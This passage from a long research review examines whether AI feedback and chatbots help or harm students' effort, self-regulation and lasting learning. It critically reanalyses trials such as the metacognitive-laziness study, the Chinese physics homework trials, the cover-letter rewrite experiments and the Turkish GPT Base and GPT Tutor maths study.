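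Trust in the chatbot after the task correlated with following flawed advice (0.44), as did satisfaction with it (0.35). Pitts and colleagues suggest a "false-confidence loop", in which each accepted suggestion increases trust and makes the next one easier to accept. The loop may exist, but correlations can't establish it. Students who missed the errors had no reason to lose trust in the chatbot, which could explain the correlation with trust without a loop. The lack of a significant link with trust in AI before the task fits this simpler explanation better.

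Tao and colleagues found that students accepted every AI suggestion about as often when they had to decide on each one separately as when a single button accepted them all. They had expected separate decisions to reduce wholesale acceptance. Of the 62 students who had the button, 20 (32 per cent) accepted the whole list at once, while 20 of the 65 without it (31 per cent) accepted every suggestion one by one. With groups of this size, the study could have missed a difference of 15 percentage points in either direction, so the button, which designers could easily change, may still matter somewhat. It clearly isn't the only cause, because many students accepted everything without it.

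Deadlines and grades may matter more than any of these. According to Hardman, when the students in Cui's study were working for deadlines and grades, 64.6 per cent of their AI use replaced their own thinking, compared with 5.3 per cent when they were exploring something that interested them. Because these were the same students, differences in ability or character can't easily explain the gap. But the tasks may have differed, since people rarely write formal essays out of curiosity, and the figures cover AI use in general rather than feedback specifically. If pressure has a similar effect on how students treat feedback, the same student may check every comment on one draft and accept the comments on the next without checking them. That would fit *Is Gen AI an editor or a revision tool?*, a case study of language learners that describes passive, adaptive and reflective ways of revising with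 AI and warns against treating them as fixed types of student.

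## Does AI feedback reduce students' effort and self-regulation?

A student who accepts an AI comment without checking it saves effort at the time. It is harder to establish whether doing so also makes her worse at checking her own work, because researchers have to find a change in how she studies and then trace it to the AI feedback. Three randomised studies have attempted something like this. The best evidence of harm comes from a high school in China, where students who could request AI feedback on physics problems later rated their own autonomy lower than classmates who could not. The results of the other two studies don't fully support their published conclusions.

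### What happens when the prompts stop

In *Impact of AI assistance on student agency*, Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues (2024) studied 1,625 students in 10 courses who reviewed learning materials their classmates had written. An AI system commented on the reviews and prompted students to improve any that were too general or lacked detail. The data come from 2020, and the system used rules and measures of text similarity rather than generative AI, so the study is only indirect evidence about the feedback students get from chatbots today.

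Every student received these prompts for four weeks. The researchers then randomly divided the students into four groups for another four weeks. One group kept the prompts, one stopped getting them, one got a self-monitoring checklist instead, and one got both.

*Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it* (Hedrih, 2024) reports on 11,243 reviews from the second period. Students who lost the prompts wrote shorter reviews that were less relevant to the material and more similar to their own earlier comments. More of their reviews were also flagged as needing revision. But these students did not spend significantly less time on their reviews, so there is no clear sign that they tried less hard.

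Darvishi and colleagues concluded that students "tended to rely on rather than learn from AI assistance". Their experiment shows that the students' reviews depended on the prompts, but it can't show that the students learned nothing, because every student started with prompts and nobody knows how good their reviews would have been without them. Suppose reviews would have scored 50 out of 100 without any AI, and scored 70 with prompts and 60 after the prompts stopped. Those students would have kept half of the improvement. If the last score had been 50, they would have kept none of it, and if it had been 40, the prompts would have left them worse off. The researchers could only compare students who lost the prompts with students who kept them, and the students who lost them would do worse in all three cases.

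The measures of quality also favoured the groups with prompts, because students are bound to make fewer mistakes of a particular kind while they are being warned about them. For example, the system looked for comments that repeated a student's earlier ones, and the researchers then counted repetition as a sign of a poor review.

The checklist was meant to help students do this checking themselves. Darvishi and colleagues say it could partly fill the gap, while Hedrih says students with the checklist wrote reviews about as poor as those from students with no help. Both sources agree that it worked less well than the prompts. Students who had the checklist and the prompts together did best on average, but not significantly better than students with prompts alone.

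The title of Darvishi and colleagues' study refers to agency, meaning students' ability to take charge of their own learning. As Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters*, Darvishi and colleagues did not measure agency directly. They inferred its loss from the drop in the quality of the reviews. That is a large inference, because students who write worse reviews without AI help may still be able to manage their own learning.

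Students don't always rely on this kind of help, either. In another peer-review study, *AI assistance in peer feedback provision*, only 9 per cent of the AI suggestions (690 of them) led a student to revise anything. Most suggestions were positive and focused on strengths, so many probably didn't call for a change. Students were more likely to revise when a suggestion was less accurate or less complete, perhaps because it seemed to need correcting. If so, some students were reading the suggestions critically.

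### Where "metacognitive laziness" comes from

The best-known phrase in this debate is "metacognitive laziness", from Fan, Tang and colleagues' *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024). They define it as depending on AI, handing monitoring and evaluation over to it, and connecting those activities less well with the task. Their paper is separate from the 2026 proposal about metacognitive offloading.

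Their experiment took place in a laboratory in the summer of 2023, with 117 university students who spoke English as a second language. The students first spent two hours reading about AI, scaffolding (temporary support for learners) and differentiated teaching, and writing a short essay in English on what education might look like in 2035. They then had an hour to revise the essay. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four conditions, with between 25 and 35 students in each:

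- no extra support
- ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, which already had the readings, the marking rubric and the student's essay, and which the researchers had restricted to giving advice
- a live chat with an experienced teacher of academic writing
- a set of "checklist tools" that commented on grammar, academic style, originality and content when the student pressed a button

The checklist tools used GPT-4 for some of their comments, so two of the four groups received AI feedback, one in a conversation and the other as a fixed set of checks.

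Essays in the ChatGPT group improved by 3.6 points out of 25, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 points in the other groups, even when students could talk to an expert. This difference was statistically significant, but the ChatGPT group had started with the weakest drafts, averaging 13.5 points against 14.7 in the group with no support. After revision, the averages were 17.1 and 16.3. More than half of the ChatGPT group's extra improvement therefore made up for its lower starting score, and a final gap of 0.8 points could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. Some students also pasted in sentences that ChatGPT had offered as examples, so part of the improvement was ChatGPT's own writing.

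The groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned. On a test about AI in education, scores rose by 19 percentage points in the ChatGPT group and by 20 in the group with no support. On a transfer test about AI in healthcare, all four groups averaged between 77 and 79 per cent.

Fan and colleagues treat this result as support for their worry that students who let AI regulate their learning will transfer less of what they learn. But if that had done damage, the ChatGPT group should have scored lower than the others, and it didn't. The tests were also poorly matched to the help students received, since they used multiple-choice questions, such as what artificial general intelligence is, while ChatGPT had helped with an essay. And all the students had spent two hours reading and writing under the same conditions before any of them got support, so they had probably learned much of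 what they knew for the test by then. It would have been better to test them by having them write or revise another essay alone.

### Do the logs show laziness?

The evidence for metacognitive laziness comes mostly from logs of students' clicks, mouse movements and typing, which software sorted into activities. For example, opening the instructions or the rubric counted as orientation, and looking at the timer counted as monitoring.

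Simple counts of these activities give little support to the idea. While revising, students with ChatGPT returned to the instructions and the rubric more often than students without support, and they did not plan or monitor significantly less. They read the source materials less, but so did students who talked to the human expert.

Only the group with the checklist tools evaluated its work more often than the group without support, partly because of how the researchers defined evaluation. The software counted going from the essay to the checklist tools as evaluating, but counted asking ChatGPT whether an argument held together as "Other". A student could have spent the whole hour discussing her essay's weaknesses with ChatGPT without adding to her evaluation count.

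The researchers put more weight on the order of activities. They calculated how often students moved from each activity to each of the others. Students with ChatGPT tended to go back and forth between their essay and the chat window, while students without support went from the essay to the readings or the instructions. Some difference of this kind was unavoidable, because students without support had no chat window and the shares of moves from each activity must add up to 100 per cent. If a larger share of a student's moves from her essay are to the chat window, a smaller share must be to everything else.

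Comparing ChatGPT with the human expert is fairer because both groups could chat. Students with the expert moved more often between the essay and the readings, and between orientation and evaluation, than students with ChatGPT. This is the study's best evidence that ChatGPT narrowed what students did, but it comes from groups of 35 and 25 students, and the researchers highlighted differences of more than 10 percentage points without reporting whether they were statistically significant. Some of the difference may also be due to speed, because ChatGPT replied within 10 to 30 seconds, while the expert probably took longer to type an answer, which would have given students time to look something up.

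Students with ChatGPT also did not report making less effort. They rated their effort at 3.86 out of 5 on average, against 3.79 among students without support. Their interest in the task was no lower either. These results make "laziness" a poor description of what the study found. Fan and colleagues themselves call the problem "potential" and list the lack of a proper measure of it among the study's limitations.

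Checking less can also be a sensible way to work. *Metacognitive Laziness vs. Productive Struggle* (Machajewski, 2026) draws on cognitive load theory to separate effort that builds understanding from effort that only tires students out, such as formatting references. In Fan's study, ChatGPT already had the rubric, so students had less need to keep comparing their essays with it themselves. Whether this harmed their learning depends on what the course was meant to teach, just as using a calculator matters more in an arithmetic lesson than in a physics lesson. The logs can't show whether students lost anything. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask them to assess an unmarked draft without help.

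Later writers have often left out this caution. Machajewski says that students who used ChatGPT showed "measurably reduced engagement" in regulating their learning. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) cites the trial as an indication that frequent use of generative AI can foster metacognitive laziness. But the students in the trial used ChatGPT for at most one hour, and the researchers did not compare frequent users with occasional ones.

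### Two trials with physics homework

Dai and colleagues followed students for longer and measured self-regulation with questionnaires. Both of their trials lasted five weeks and involved the same year group at a high school in southwest China. Because the school banned smart devices in classrooms, students received all AI feedback on paper.

In the first trial, students marked the physics homework problems they had got wrong, and the system returned these problems to two of the three groups two days later and again on the seventh day. One group received the problems with AI hints in one booklet and the workbook's answers and explanations in another. The researchers told these students to try each problem alone before turning to the hints, and to look at the answers last. The second group received the workbook answers but no AI hints. The control group reported its mistakes in the same way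 but got nothing back. Dai and colleagues call this compulsory use because teachers built the reporting and review into daily homework.

The hints explained the relevant principles and suggested a direction, but did not give the solution. They also seem to have been good, since three expert teachers who didn't know where the feedback came from rated them about as highly as feedback from ten physics teachers.

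In the second trial, a semester later, students could ask for AI feedback when they wanted it. One group named the problem or topic giving them trouble and chose between hints, an explanation of the concept and more practice problems. Another group only named the problem, and the system chose the kind of help. A control group had no access to the AI feedback.

The results below show how many standard deviations each group differed from the control group in the same trial. The researchers split students into thirds by their scores on their previous physics exam. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

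| Group and outcome | Top third | Middle third | Bottom third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First trial (121 students)** | | | |
| AI hints and workbook answers: exam | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.67* |
| AI hints and workbook answers: self-regulation | −0.48* | −0.17 | −0.31 |
| Workbook answers only: exam | −0.04 | −0.54* | 0.74 |
| Workbook answers only: self-regulation | −0.97* | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| **Second trial (266 students)** | | | |
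| AI help that students chose: exam | 0.38* | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| AI help that students chose: autonomy | −0.12 | −0.20 | −0.38* |

Low achievers who received AI hints in the first trial did much better in the exam than low achievers in the control group. Those who got only the workbook answers gained slightly more than those who got hints (0.74), though this result just missed significance. The system made both the hints and answers-only groups go back over their mistakes, and this extra practice may have helped more than the AI did. One low achiever reported knowing that going over mistakes was important but normally paying little attention to it.

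The same comparison gives no sign that AI hints worsened the drop in self-regulation among high achievers. The drop was 0.48 standard deviations with the hints and 0.97 without them, though the difference was not significant. The review routine itself is a more likely cause, because strong students usually have their own ways of reviewing, and the system decided for them what to review and when. Dai and colleagues suggest that this interruption explains why high achievers gained nothing in the exam, and it would explain the drop in self-regulation just as well.

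Among students in the middle third, those with only the workbook answers did worse in the exam than the control group. Those who also had the hints did not, and they scored significantly higher than the students with only the answers. One student said that after using the workbook answers, "I was unsure whether I had actually mastered the material." This fits the concern that students rely on answers instead of doing the thinking themselves, but the comparison involves only 14 students with hints and 10 without.

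The second trial gives stronger evidence that AI feedback can reduce students' autonomy, because the control group differed from the others only in having no AI help. Overall, students who could choose their help scored 0.27 standard deviations lower on autonomy than the control group. The drop was in the part of the questionnaire closest to self-regulation, where it reached 0.55 standard deviations among low achievers. The questionnaire's measure of autonomy also included students' beliefs about their relationships with teachers and classmates, which did not change significantly.

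Even so, it is not obvious how the AI feedback could have caused this. Fewer than half of the students with access to the system ever used it, and students in the bottom third averaged between four and five requests in five weeks, which is very little feedback to produce a drop of this size. The group for whom the system chose the kind of help had access to the same feedback and used it about as much, but its autonomy barely dropped (0.04). If receiving AI feedback reduced students' self-regulation, both groups should have been affected.

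The questionnaire answers may reflect a change in how students saw themselves. A student who has a notebook full of instructions for requesting help but never uses them may decide she is less organised than she thought. Dai and colleagues did not test this. Comparing the answers with logs of how students studied would help to distinguish a change in habits from a change in self-image.

### Are weaker students more at risk?

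Dai and colleagues recommend more compulsory support for lower achievers and more freedom for higher achievers to ask for help. Each trial seems to support half of this advice. When use was compulsory, low achievers gained and high achievers lost some self-regulation. The reverse happened when help was given on request.

This pattern is based on small groups. In the first trial, the estimate for low achievers comes from comparing 13 students who had AI hints with 10 who had no help. The uncertainty interval around their gain of 0.67 runs from about 0.03 to 1.3, which is from almost no improvement to a very large one. The groups in the second trial were larger, with 23 to 36 students in each third. In both trials, about a quarter of the students or slightly more did not complete all the tests and questionnaires.

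A significant result in one third of students and a non-significant result in another doesn't mean that the two groups differ. In the first trial, self-regulation fell by 0.48 among high achievers and by 0.31 among low achievers. The difference is 0.17, plus or minus 0.8, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors. For autonomy in the second trial, the difference between high and low achievers is 0.27, plus or minus 0.5. Both ranges include zero, so neither trial shows that AI feedback affects the self-regulation of one kind of student more than another.

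Exam results in the second trial are the exception. High achievers who could choose their help gained 0.38 while low achievers lost 0.20, a difference of 0.57, plus or minus 0.4. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the number of comparisons. The two trials included 24 comparisons between a third of the students and its control group, covering exams and self-regulation or autonomy. About one of these should be significant by chance, but six were.

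The interviews suggest why stronger students got more out of the feedback they asked for. Five out of six interviewed students from the middle and bottom thirds said they had only glanced at it or had looked at the practice problems without trying them. High achievers worked through the hints and problems, and some made personal notebooks out of their feedback sheets. For weaker students, the more immediate risk may be that they request feedback and do little with it. Requiring them to try the problems could help, in line with Dai and colleagues' recommendations.

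The evidence for matching the type of support to the type of student is still weak. Nobody randomly assigned students to compulsory use or help on request. The two trials also took place in different semesters, offered different kinds of help and used different questionnaires, and any of these differences could explain the reversal. A trial that randomly assigned high and low achievers to one arrangement or the other at the same time would support the advice much better.

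### What a survey adds

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) asked about habits over a longer period than five weeks. They surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. The students rated how much they trusted and used generative AI in their coursework, and how much they reflected on their understanding, wanted to know why things work, and thought critically.

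A student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average would typically score 0.66 standard deviations below average on self-reported reflection, 0.41 below on critical thinking and 0.21 below on the need to understand. Students who trusted AI more also used it more. Students who enjoyed technology, felt confident with it and were comfortable taking risks also used AI more, and they reported less reflection and critical thinking. These links were similar for students with a lot of AI experience and those with little.

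These associations are strong, at least for reflection, but they can't show that AI use caused the difference. In their statistical model, the researchers assumed from theory that trust influences use and that use influences thinking habits, then used the survey data to estimate the strength of each link. The same data would also fit another explanation, that students who don't much like reflecting may turn to AI to avoid it.

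All the answers are self-reports from a single questionnaire that took seven to ten minutes. They cover every use of AI in coursework, so they don't distinguish students who ask for comments on a draft from those who ask for the finished solution.

Choudhuri and colleagues state that they report associations rather than causation, but they also propose a "cognitive debt cycle", in which handing work to AI weakens students' abilities and so makes them need AI more. The news outlet SAN went further and ran the story under the headline *America’s STEM students are falling into an ‘AI dependence spiral’*. The researchers surveyed each student only once, so they could not track a spiral over time. They would need to survey the same students repeatedly to see whether heavier AI use comes before or after a drop in reflection.

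*Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* also notes that undergraduates who often used chatbots to learn their subject reported less autonomy than those who rarely did. The same difficulty applies here, because students who already felt less able to manage on their own would have good reason to use a chatbot more.

However, at least one randomised trial shows that learning from AI doesn't always make students feel less in control. *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI agent that lectured and answered questions with a human teacher and with a self-paced online course that included a chatbot. Students with the AI agent reported the most control over their learning. Because the online course also had a chatbot, the way the AI was built into the lesson seems to have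 mattered. But the agent taught students rather than commenting on their work, and students can feel in control without planning or checking anything well.

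## Do students learn from AI feedback, and does the gain last without it?

A teacher might accept a small loss of autonomy if AI feedback taught students something they could still do without AI. Three results can look like evidence of such learning: a better revision, better later work without AI, and knowledge that lasts for weeks or months. The evidence is good for revisions and mixed for later work. Very little evidence exists on lasting knowledge, because most researchers test students within days. The clearest gains without AI come from experiments in which people saw a finished AI rewrite, the kind of help many designers of educational AI try to withhold.

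### Better revisions

In *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*, 459 upper secondary students wrote an argumentative essay in English, a foreign language for them. Some then revised it with comments from GPT-3.5-turbo, and the others revised it without feedback. Essays revised with the comments improved by 0.19 standard deviations more, which puts the average student who had them ahead of about 58 per cent of those who didn't. The gain is modest, especially since the comparison was with no feedback at all, and better revisions can't show that students learned.

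Improving on a trained person's comments is harder for AI. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the trial with 354 economics students that the Stanford review summarised. Eleven teaching assistants at the University of Michigan commented on drafts of two essays, each with AI suggestions for one essay and without them for the other. For every item in the marking rubric, the AI model GPT-4o picked out the relevant sentences, judged whether the student had met the requirement and drafted a comment. The assistants could use, edit or ignore it.

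The AI's draft comments were mostly questions. For example, one student had analysed how a growing taste for oat milk affected the oat milk market, but had left out almond milk. The AI suggested asking the student how consumers see the relationship between almond milk and its alternatives, without giving away that almond milk and oat milk are substitutes.

Students' scores rose from 47 per cent on the first draft to 69 per cent on the revision when the assistants had AI suggestions, and from 50 to 67 per cent when they did not. After adjusting for first drafts and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimated the advantage of AI suggestions at 5 percentage points, or about two more rubric items. They report this as *d* = 0.50, but scores on the revised essays had a standard deviation of 17 points, so the effect is closer to 0.3 by the usual definition.

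The scoring may also have favoured the AI group, because the researchers marked the essays with the same AI process that had drafted the suggestions. A human expert agreed with 85 per cent of its judgements on a sample of 60 essays, so the marks are reasonable, but students in the AI group had already received comments based on the same kind of judgement. They also got much more feedback, 286 words per essay against 157, and longer comments from the assistants alone might also have helped.

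### From a better revision to a later test

The day after the final draft was due, students could take an extra-credit quiz on the economic concepts in the assignment. After adjustment, students whose assistants had used AI scored 0.7 points lower than the others, a difference well within chance. Their raw average was higher, at 59 per cent against 56, but only because more of the other group's quizzes came from the second assignment, where scores were about 35 points lower.

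That adjustment is itself flawed because Lu and colleagues also held the quality of the final draft constant. If AI feedback taught students economics by getting them to write a better revision, this would remove part of the benefit from the result. But that part is tiny, because each extra point on the revision went with only 0.09 extra points on the quiz. A revision that was 5 points better would add less than half a point, so the total effect on the quiz is still close to zero.

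The additional improvement in the students' essays didn't carry over. The students may still have learned from feedback, since both groups had comments from trained assistants. Lu and colleagues suggest that students had too little practice, because an essay usually gave them only one chance to use each concept. For example, a student who is asked who bears the burden of a tax can add a sentence about producers and not think about the question again.

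Students may learn about as much from AI feedback as from educators' feedback. Walker and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Meyer and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, that found similar learning outcomes. High school and college students found the AI feedback clearer, more useful and more motivating, but they didn't learn more from it. Weidlich also found that students preferred AI feedback, though they improved more with a teacher's. Similar outcomes would still be a good reason to use AI in a school whose teachers have no time to comment on every draft.

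### What can an AI rewrite teach?

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, ran three large experiments that tested people without AI after they had practised with it. The participants were adults recruited online, most of whom had college degrees. They all first tried to improve a badly written cover letter, then took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to navigate. After practising on another letter, they had seven minutes to rewrite a new one without AI, with copying and pasting disabled.

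The AI tool rewrote a whole letter at once according to the five principles. In one example, it shortened a wordy application and turned the applicant's strengths into a list with labels. The researchers compared it with different alternatives in each experiment:

- *Practice experiment* (2,238 people): practising with the tool, practising without it, or not practising.
- *Editor experiment* (2,997 people): everyone rewrote a letter alone, then improved it the next day with the AI tool, with comments and a rewrite from a professional editor, or with a Google search for examples and tips.
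- *Example experiment* (2,003 people): practising with the tool, practising without it, or only looking at an AI rewrite that they couldn't edit.

The table gives the results of the test without AI. The scores measure how well the letters followed the five principles. Separate raters also read pairs of letters and chose the applicant they would rather interview.

| Comparison | Difference in score (*d*) | Chosen for interview |
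|---|---|---|
| AI tool or practising alone (practice experiment) | 0.38 | 54% and 50% |
| AI tool or no practice | 0.47 | 54% and 47% |
| AI tool or professional editor | 0.20 | 51% and 51% |
| AI tool or Google search | 0.46 | 51% and 47% |
| AI tool or practising alone (example experiment) | 0.34 | 51% and 47% |
| AI example only or practising alone | 0.37 | 52% and 47% |

People who practised with the tool typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone, and said they made less effort. Yet they wrote better letters afterwards, and in the practice experiment their lead was just as large a day later (0.41). Of a separate group of 150 people who saw the design beforehand, 65 per cent predicted that practising alone would teach more.

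A day later, people who had practised alone did no better than people who hadn't practised at all. This makes the AI tool's lead over practising alone less impressive, but it also means that they learned nothing measurable from the extra effort. The single session lasted only about four minutes, though, and effort may help more over a term.

The 49 editors, who had an average of 25 years' experience, were a much stronger comparison. People who had used the AI tool scored slightly higher than those who had worked with an editor, but the raters liked both groups' letters equally. GPT-4o scored the letters on the five principles that the tool was built to apply. Ratings by another AI model, Claude, led to similar results, so a bias specific to GPT-4o probably doesn't explain the difference. But an editor may improve a letter in ways that the principles don't cover, so the raters' choices seem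 the fairer test, and by that test people learned equally well from the AI tool and the editors.

This experiment also most closely resembles the AI feedback students get, because participants already had their own version of the letter when the tool revised it. In the other two experiments, participants mostly watched AI fix someone else's bad letter.

In the example experiment, people who only read an AI rewrite did as well on the test as people who used the tool and could edit the result, although they spent over two minutes less on practice. The gain therefore came from seeing what the tool produced rather than from working with it. In both this experiment and the practice experiment, people who practised alone also received one AI suggestion for improving their letter, but they did worse than those who saw a complete rewrite. In this task, people learned more from a complete example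 than from a single comment.

The same may not hold for a school essay. Improvements to a cover letter are easy to see and imitate because a reader can tell at a glance that the new version is shorter and has a list. The rewritten paragraph about school start times was better because it considered other explanations for the rise in grades. A student could copy its cautious tone in her next essay and still fail to consider other explanations in an argument about phones. Lira and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics and programming, where a finished answer often doesn't show how someone reached it.

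Participants had also just learned the principles that the rewrite illustrated. A student who clicks "accept" in the middle of an assignment may not know what principles the changes illustrate. Nobody in these experiments saw a rewrite without the lesson, so the experiments can't show how much the rewrite would have taught by itself.

### Should AI withhold the answer?

*AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) explains that educational researchers call the choice between giving and withholding help the "assistance dilemma". Some designers have made it a rule not to give students direct answers. Khan Academy announced this rule when it released its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The usual reasoning is that students who are given answers put in less effort and so learn less.

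The cover-letter experiments contradict the second part of this reasoning. Lira and colleagues argue that learning depends on the quality of the material people learn from as well as on their effort, so a good example can add more than the lost effort takes away. They still think the worry about AI as a crutch is justified when AI removes effort without giving the learner anything better to learn from.

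Withholding answers doesn't guarantee learning either. In the economics trial, 93 per cent of the critical comments written with AI help supported independent learning, for example by leaving the answer for the student to find, compared with 82 per cent of those that assistants wrote alone. Quiz scores were no better, however. Walker and colleagues also report studies in which students learned no more from AI tools, including some that gave hints on request, than from ordinary static materials or online practice. In a Turkish experiment described in The Transmitter's *Many students want to learn to use artificial intelligence responsibly*, students with an AI tutor did far better during practice, but their advantage disappeared in a test without it.

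None of these results shows that answers teach more than hints. Lira and colleagues had no group that received hints, and the economics trial had none that received rewrites. The physics trial at the Chinese high school partly compared the two, but its results differed between low achievers and students in the middle third.

What a student does after seeing the answer probably matters as much as whether she sees it. In the cover-letter experiments, everyone had to write another letter without the tool after practice. They also had reason to study the example, since they could earn money for a good letter and more than nine in ten said they wanted to improve their writing. In ordinary coursework, accepting the rewrite is often the last thing a student does before handing in the essay. To copy the conditions that worked, a teacher would have to teach the principle first and set a new task without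 AI soon afterwards. A rule against showing answers would then be unnecessary for some kinds of writing, though it may still make sense for a mathematics problem with a single number as its answer.

### Does it help to wait?

Robert Bjork's list of desirable difficulties includes giving feedback less often, which might suggest delaying AI comments. But Walker and colleagues found that studies of when to provide AI support had inconsistent results. They also found that students who work independently before consulting AI may trust it less. This could help them catch wrong feedback, but it wouldn't by itself make them learn more from correct feedback.

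Lira and colleagues cite earlier research in which people learned more by trying a task before using AI than by using AI first. Their own editor experiment followed that order, with a night between the draft and the help. But all three groups waited, so the results can't show whether waiting made a difference. A useful study would compare students who get the same comments at once, after a second attempt, or the next day, and test each group without AI the same length of time after it gets the comments. Otherwise, students who get later feedback might score better only because they have had less time to forget it.

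### What do the pooled results compare?

Averages across many studies mostly don't show whether students learn from AI feedback. Kaliisa and colleagues, for example, compared AI feedback with feedback from teachers or other students. Their 41 articles covered 4,813 students, but the average of *g* = 0.25 in favour of AI comes from only the 11 articles that compared students' performance after the feedback. Another 14 compared how much students had improved since an earlier test, and their average was 0.36, with an even wider uncertainty interval, from −0.37 to 1.1.

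Few of these studies involved the kind of AI students use now. The researchers searched the literature in January 2024 and classed 5 of the 41 articles as using generative AI. Twenty used rule-based systems such as Grammarly, which mainly correct grammar and wording. Thirty-three of the 41 were about language and writing, so the results also provide little evidence about feedback on physics or code.

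The average is sensitive to two outliers. Without them, it falls to 0.19, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.36, which is barely statistically significant. Kaliisa and colleagues sensibly give this result little weight and conclude that there is little or no evidence that AI feedback improves performance more than human feedback does.

Another of their conclusions doesn't match their figures. They report that teachers' feedback worked better than feedback from other students in the studies of improvement. But AI feedback did better than teachers' by 0.72 and worse than other students' by 0.82, which would make other students the best source of the three. Both estimates are so uncertain that either difference could be zero, so teachers shouldn't use this result to choose between their own feedback and other students'.

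The outcome measure is the larger problem for judging whether students can manage without AI. Kaliisa and colleagues define learning performance as either knowledge acquisition or performance on a task, so their average can include essays that students revised with the feedback in front of them. It doesn't show how students did on tests without AI.

A more recent meta-analysis in *Assessing Writing*, *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (2026), comes closer to answering that question. It found only a small transfer of learning to new writing tasks. People writing in a second language seemed to benefit most, with gains of *g* = 0.77 on surface features of their writing (borderline significant) and 0.46 on deeper ones. Feedback from Grammarly and from Pigai, another automated writing tool, led to statistically significant improvements in students' writing, while ChatGPT's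 effect was not significant. The differences between the tools were not significant either, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT gives worse feedback.

Newer studies have done little to fill the gap. *When technological momentum overshadows pedagogical alignment*, a review of 103 studies of AI feedback in higher education published between 2020 and 2025, found that researchers relied mainly on short interventions and people's opinions of the feedback.

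The best evidence that gains can outlast a lesson comes from related uses of AI. Walker and colleagues report that in some American studies, students who had learned new material with AI still did better on tests three days to a week later. One of these studies compared high school students who used an interactive AI tool with others who read a digital textbook. This help differs from comments on a draft, and a week is a short time in a school year.

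Older research suggests that the measured benefit of feedback may shrink over time. Kaliisa and colleagues cite a 1995 meta-analysis by Azevedo and Bernard on feedback in computer-based teaching. The average effect was 0.80 in 22 studies that tested students immediately, but 0.35 in nine studies that tested them after a delay. The averages come from different sets of studies, so part of the gap may reflect differences in the lessons. If AI feedback follows a similar pattern, though, a test at the end of the lesson could make the lasting benefit look more than twice as large as it is.

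## What happens to learning when AI does the work instead of commenting on it?

Students who get finished answers from AI during practice tend to do worse on a later unaided test than students who practise alone. The most alarming figures about AI and learning come from studies of such offloading, not from studies of feedback. But in one randomised trial, students who could use ChatGPT however they liked knew more a week later than students who couldn't use it.

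### Two chatbots in a maths class

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared AI that gives answers with AI that gives hints among nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, describes the study's four 90-minute lessons. In each, a teacher explained a topic, and students practised on a set of problems, then took an exam on similar problems without help. During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes, and a second had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which followed instructions designed by teachers and gave step-by-step hints instead of answers.

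GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor by 127 per cent. On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than the group without AI, while those who had practised with GPT Tutor scored about the same. These percentages are relative to the average score in the group without AI, so if that group had averaged 40 out of 100 on the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 33.

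Most students with GPT Base asked it for the answer, which was right only 51 per cent of the time, so they skipped the practice and copied mistakes. GPT Tutor avoided both problems because it withheld answers and the researchers had given it the correct solutions. The experiment can't show how much each of these safeguards helped. Current AI systems make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so students today would copy fewer errors but would have even less reason to work anything out themselves.

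The students did not notice the harm. Those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as students without AI, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better, although the GPT Tutor group's exam scores were no higher. Both groups had done much better in practice than they could have alone, and may have mistaken that success for learning. A student who makes this mistake has no reason to practise differently until she sees her exam result, and even then she may blame the exam rather than how she practised.

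### Ten minutes of ready answers

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect after a much shorter time. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. A randomly chosen group could use GPT-5 in a sidebar while working through a series of problems. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone. The table shows how they did on those three.

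| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group and control group | Skipped: AI group and control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The first experiment's result is too large because the exclusions removed more of the weakest members from the control group than from the AI group. Liu and colleagues left out people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. This removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based the exclusions on a test of easy fractions that everyone took before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved was 6 percentage points, down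 from 17 in the first experiment.

The evidence for reduced persistence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the difference in skipping was not significant in the second experiment, the largest. The participants' pay also did not depend on their answers, so these adults may have skipped fraction problems more readily than students would if their grades depended on them.

The results also don't show that AI made anyone worse at fractions than they were before the experiment. The control group solved its practice problems unaided and saw the correct solution after every mistake, while many people in the AI group did little practice. This lack of practice could explain the whole difference in problems solved. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the difference would have lasted until the next day.

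In the second experiment, people with access to AI reported how they had used it. The 61 per cent who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the test problems, and the 27 per cent who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent. Because people chose how to use the AI, this difference doesn't establish that hints are safe and answers are not. The remaining 12 per cent said they had not used it. They solved 89 per cent of the problems, compared with 77 per cent for the control group, which also worked without AI. They were probably more able or more determined from the start. This 12-point gap is as large as the one between the control group and those who mainly asked for answers, so differences between people could also account for much of the apparent harm from asking for answers.

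### A week and 45 days later

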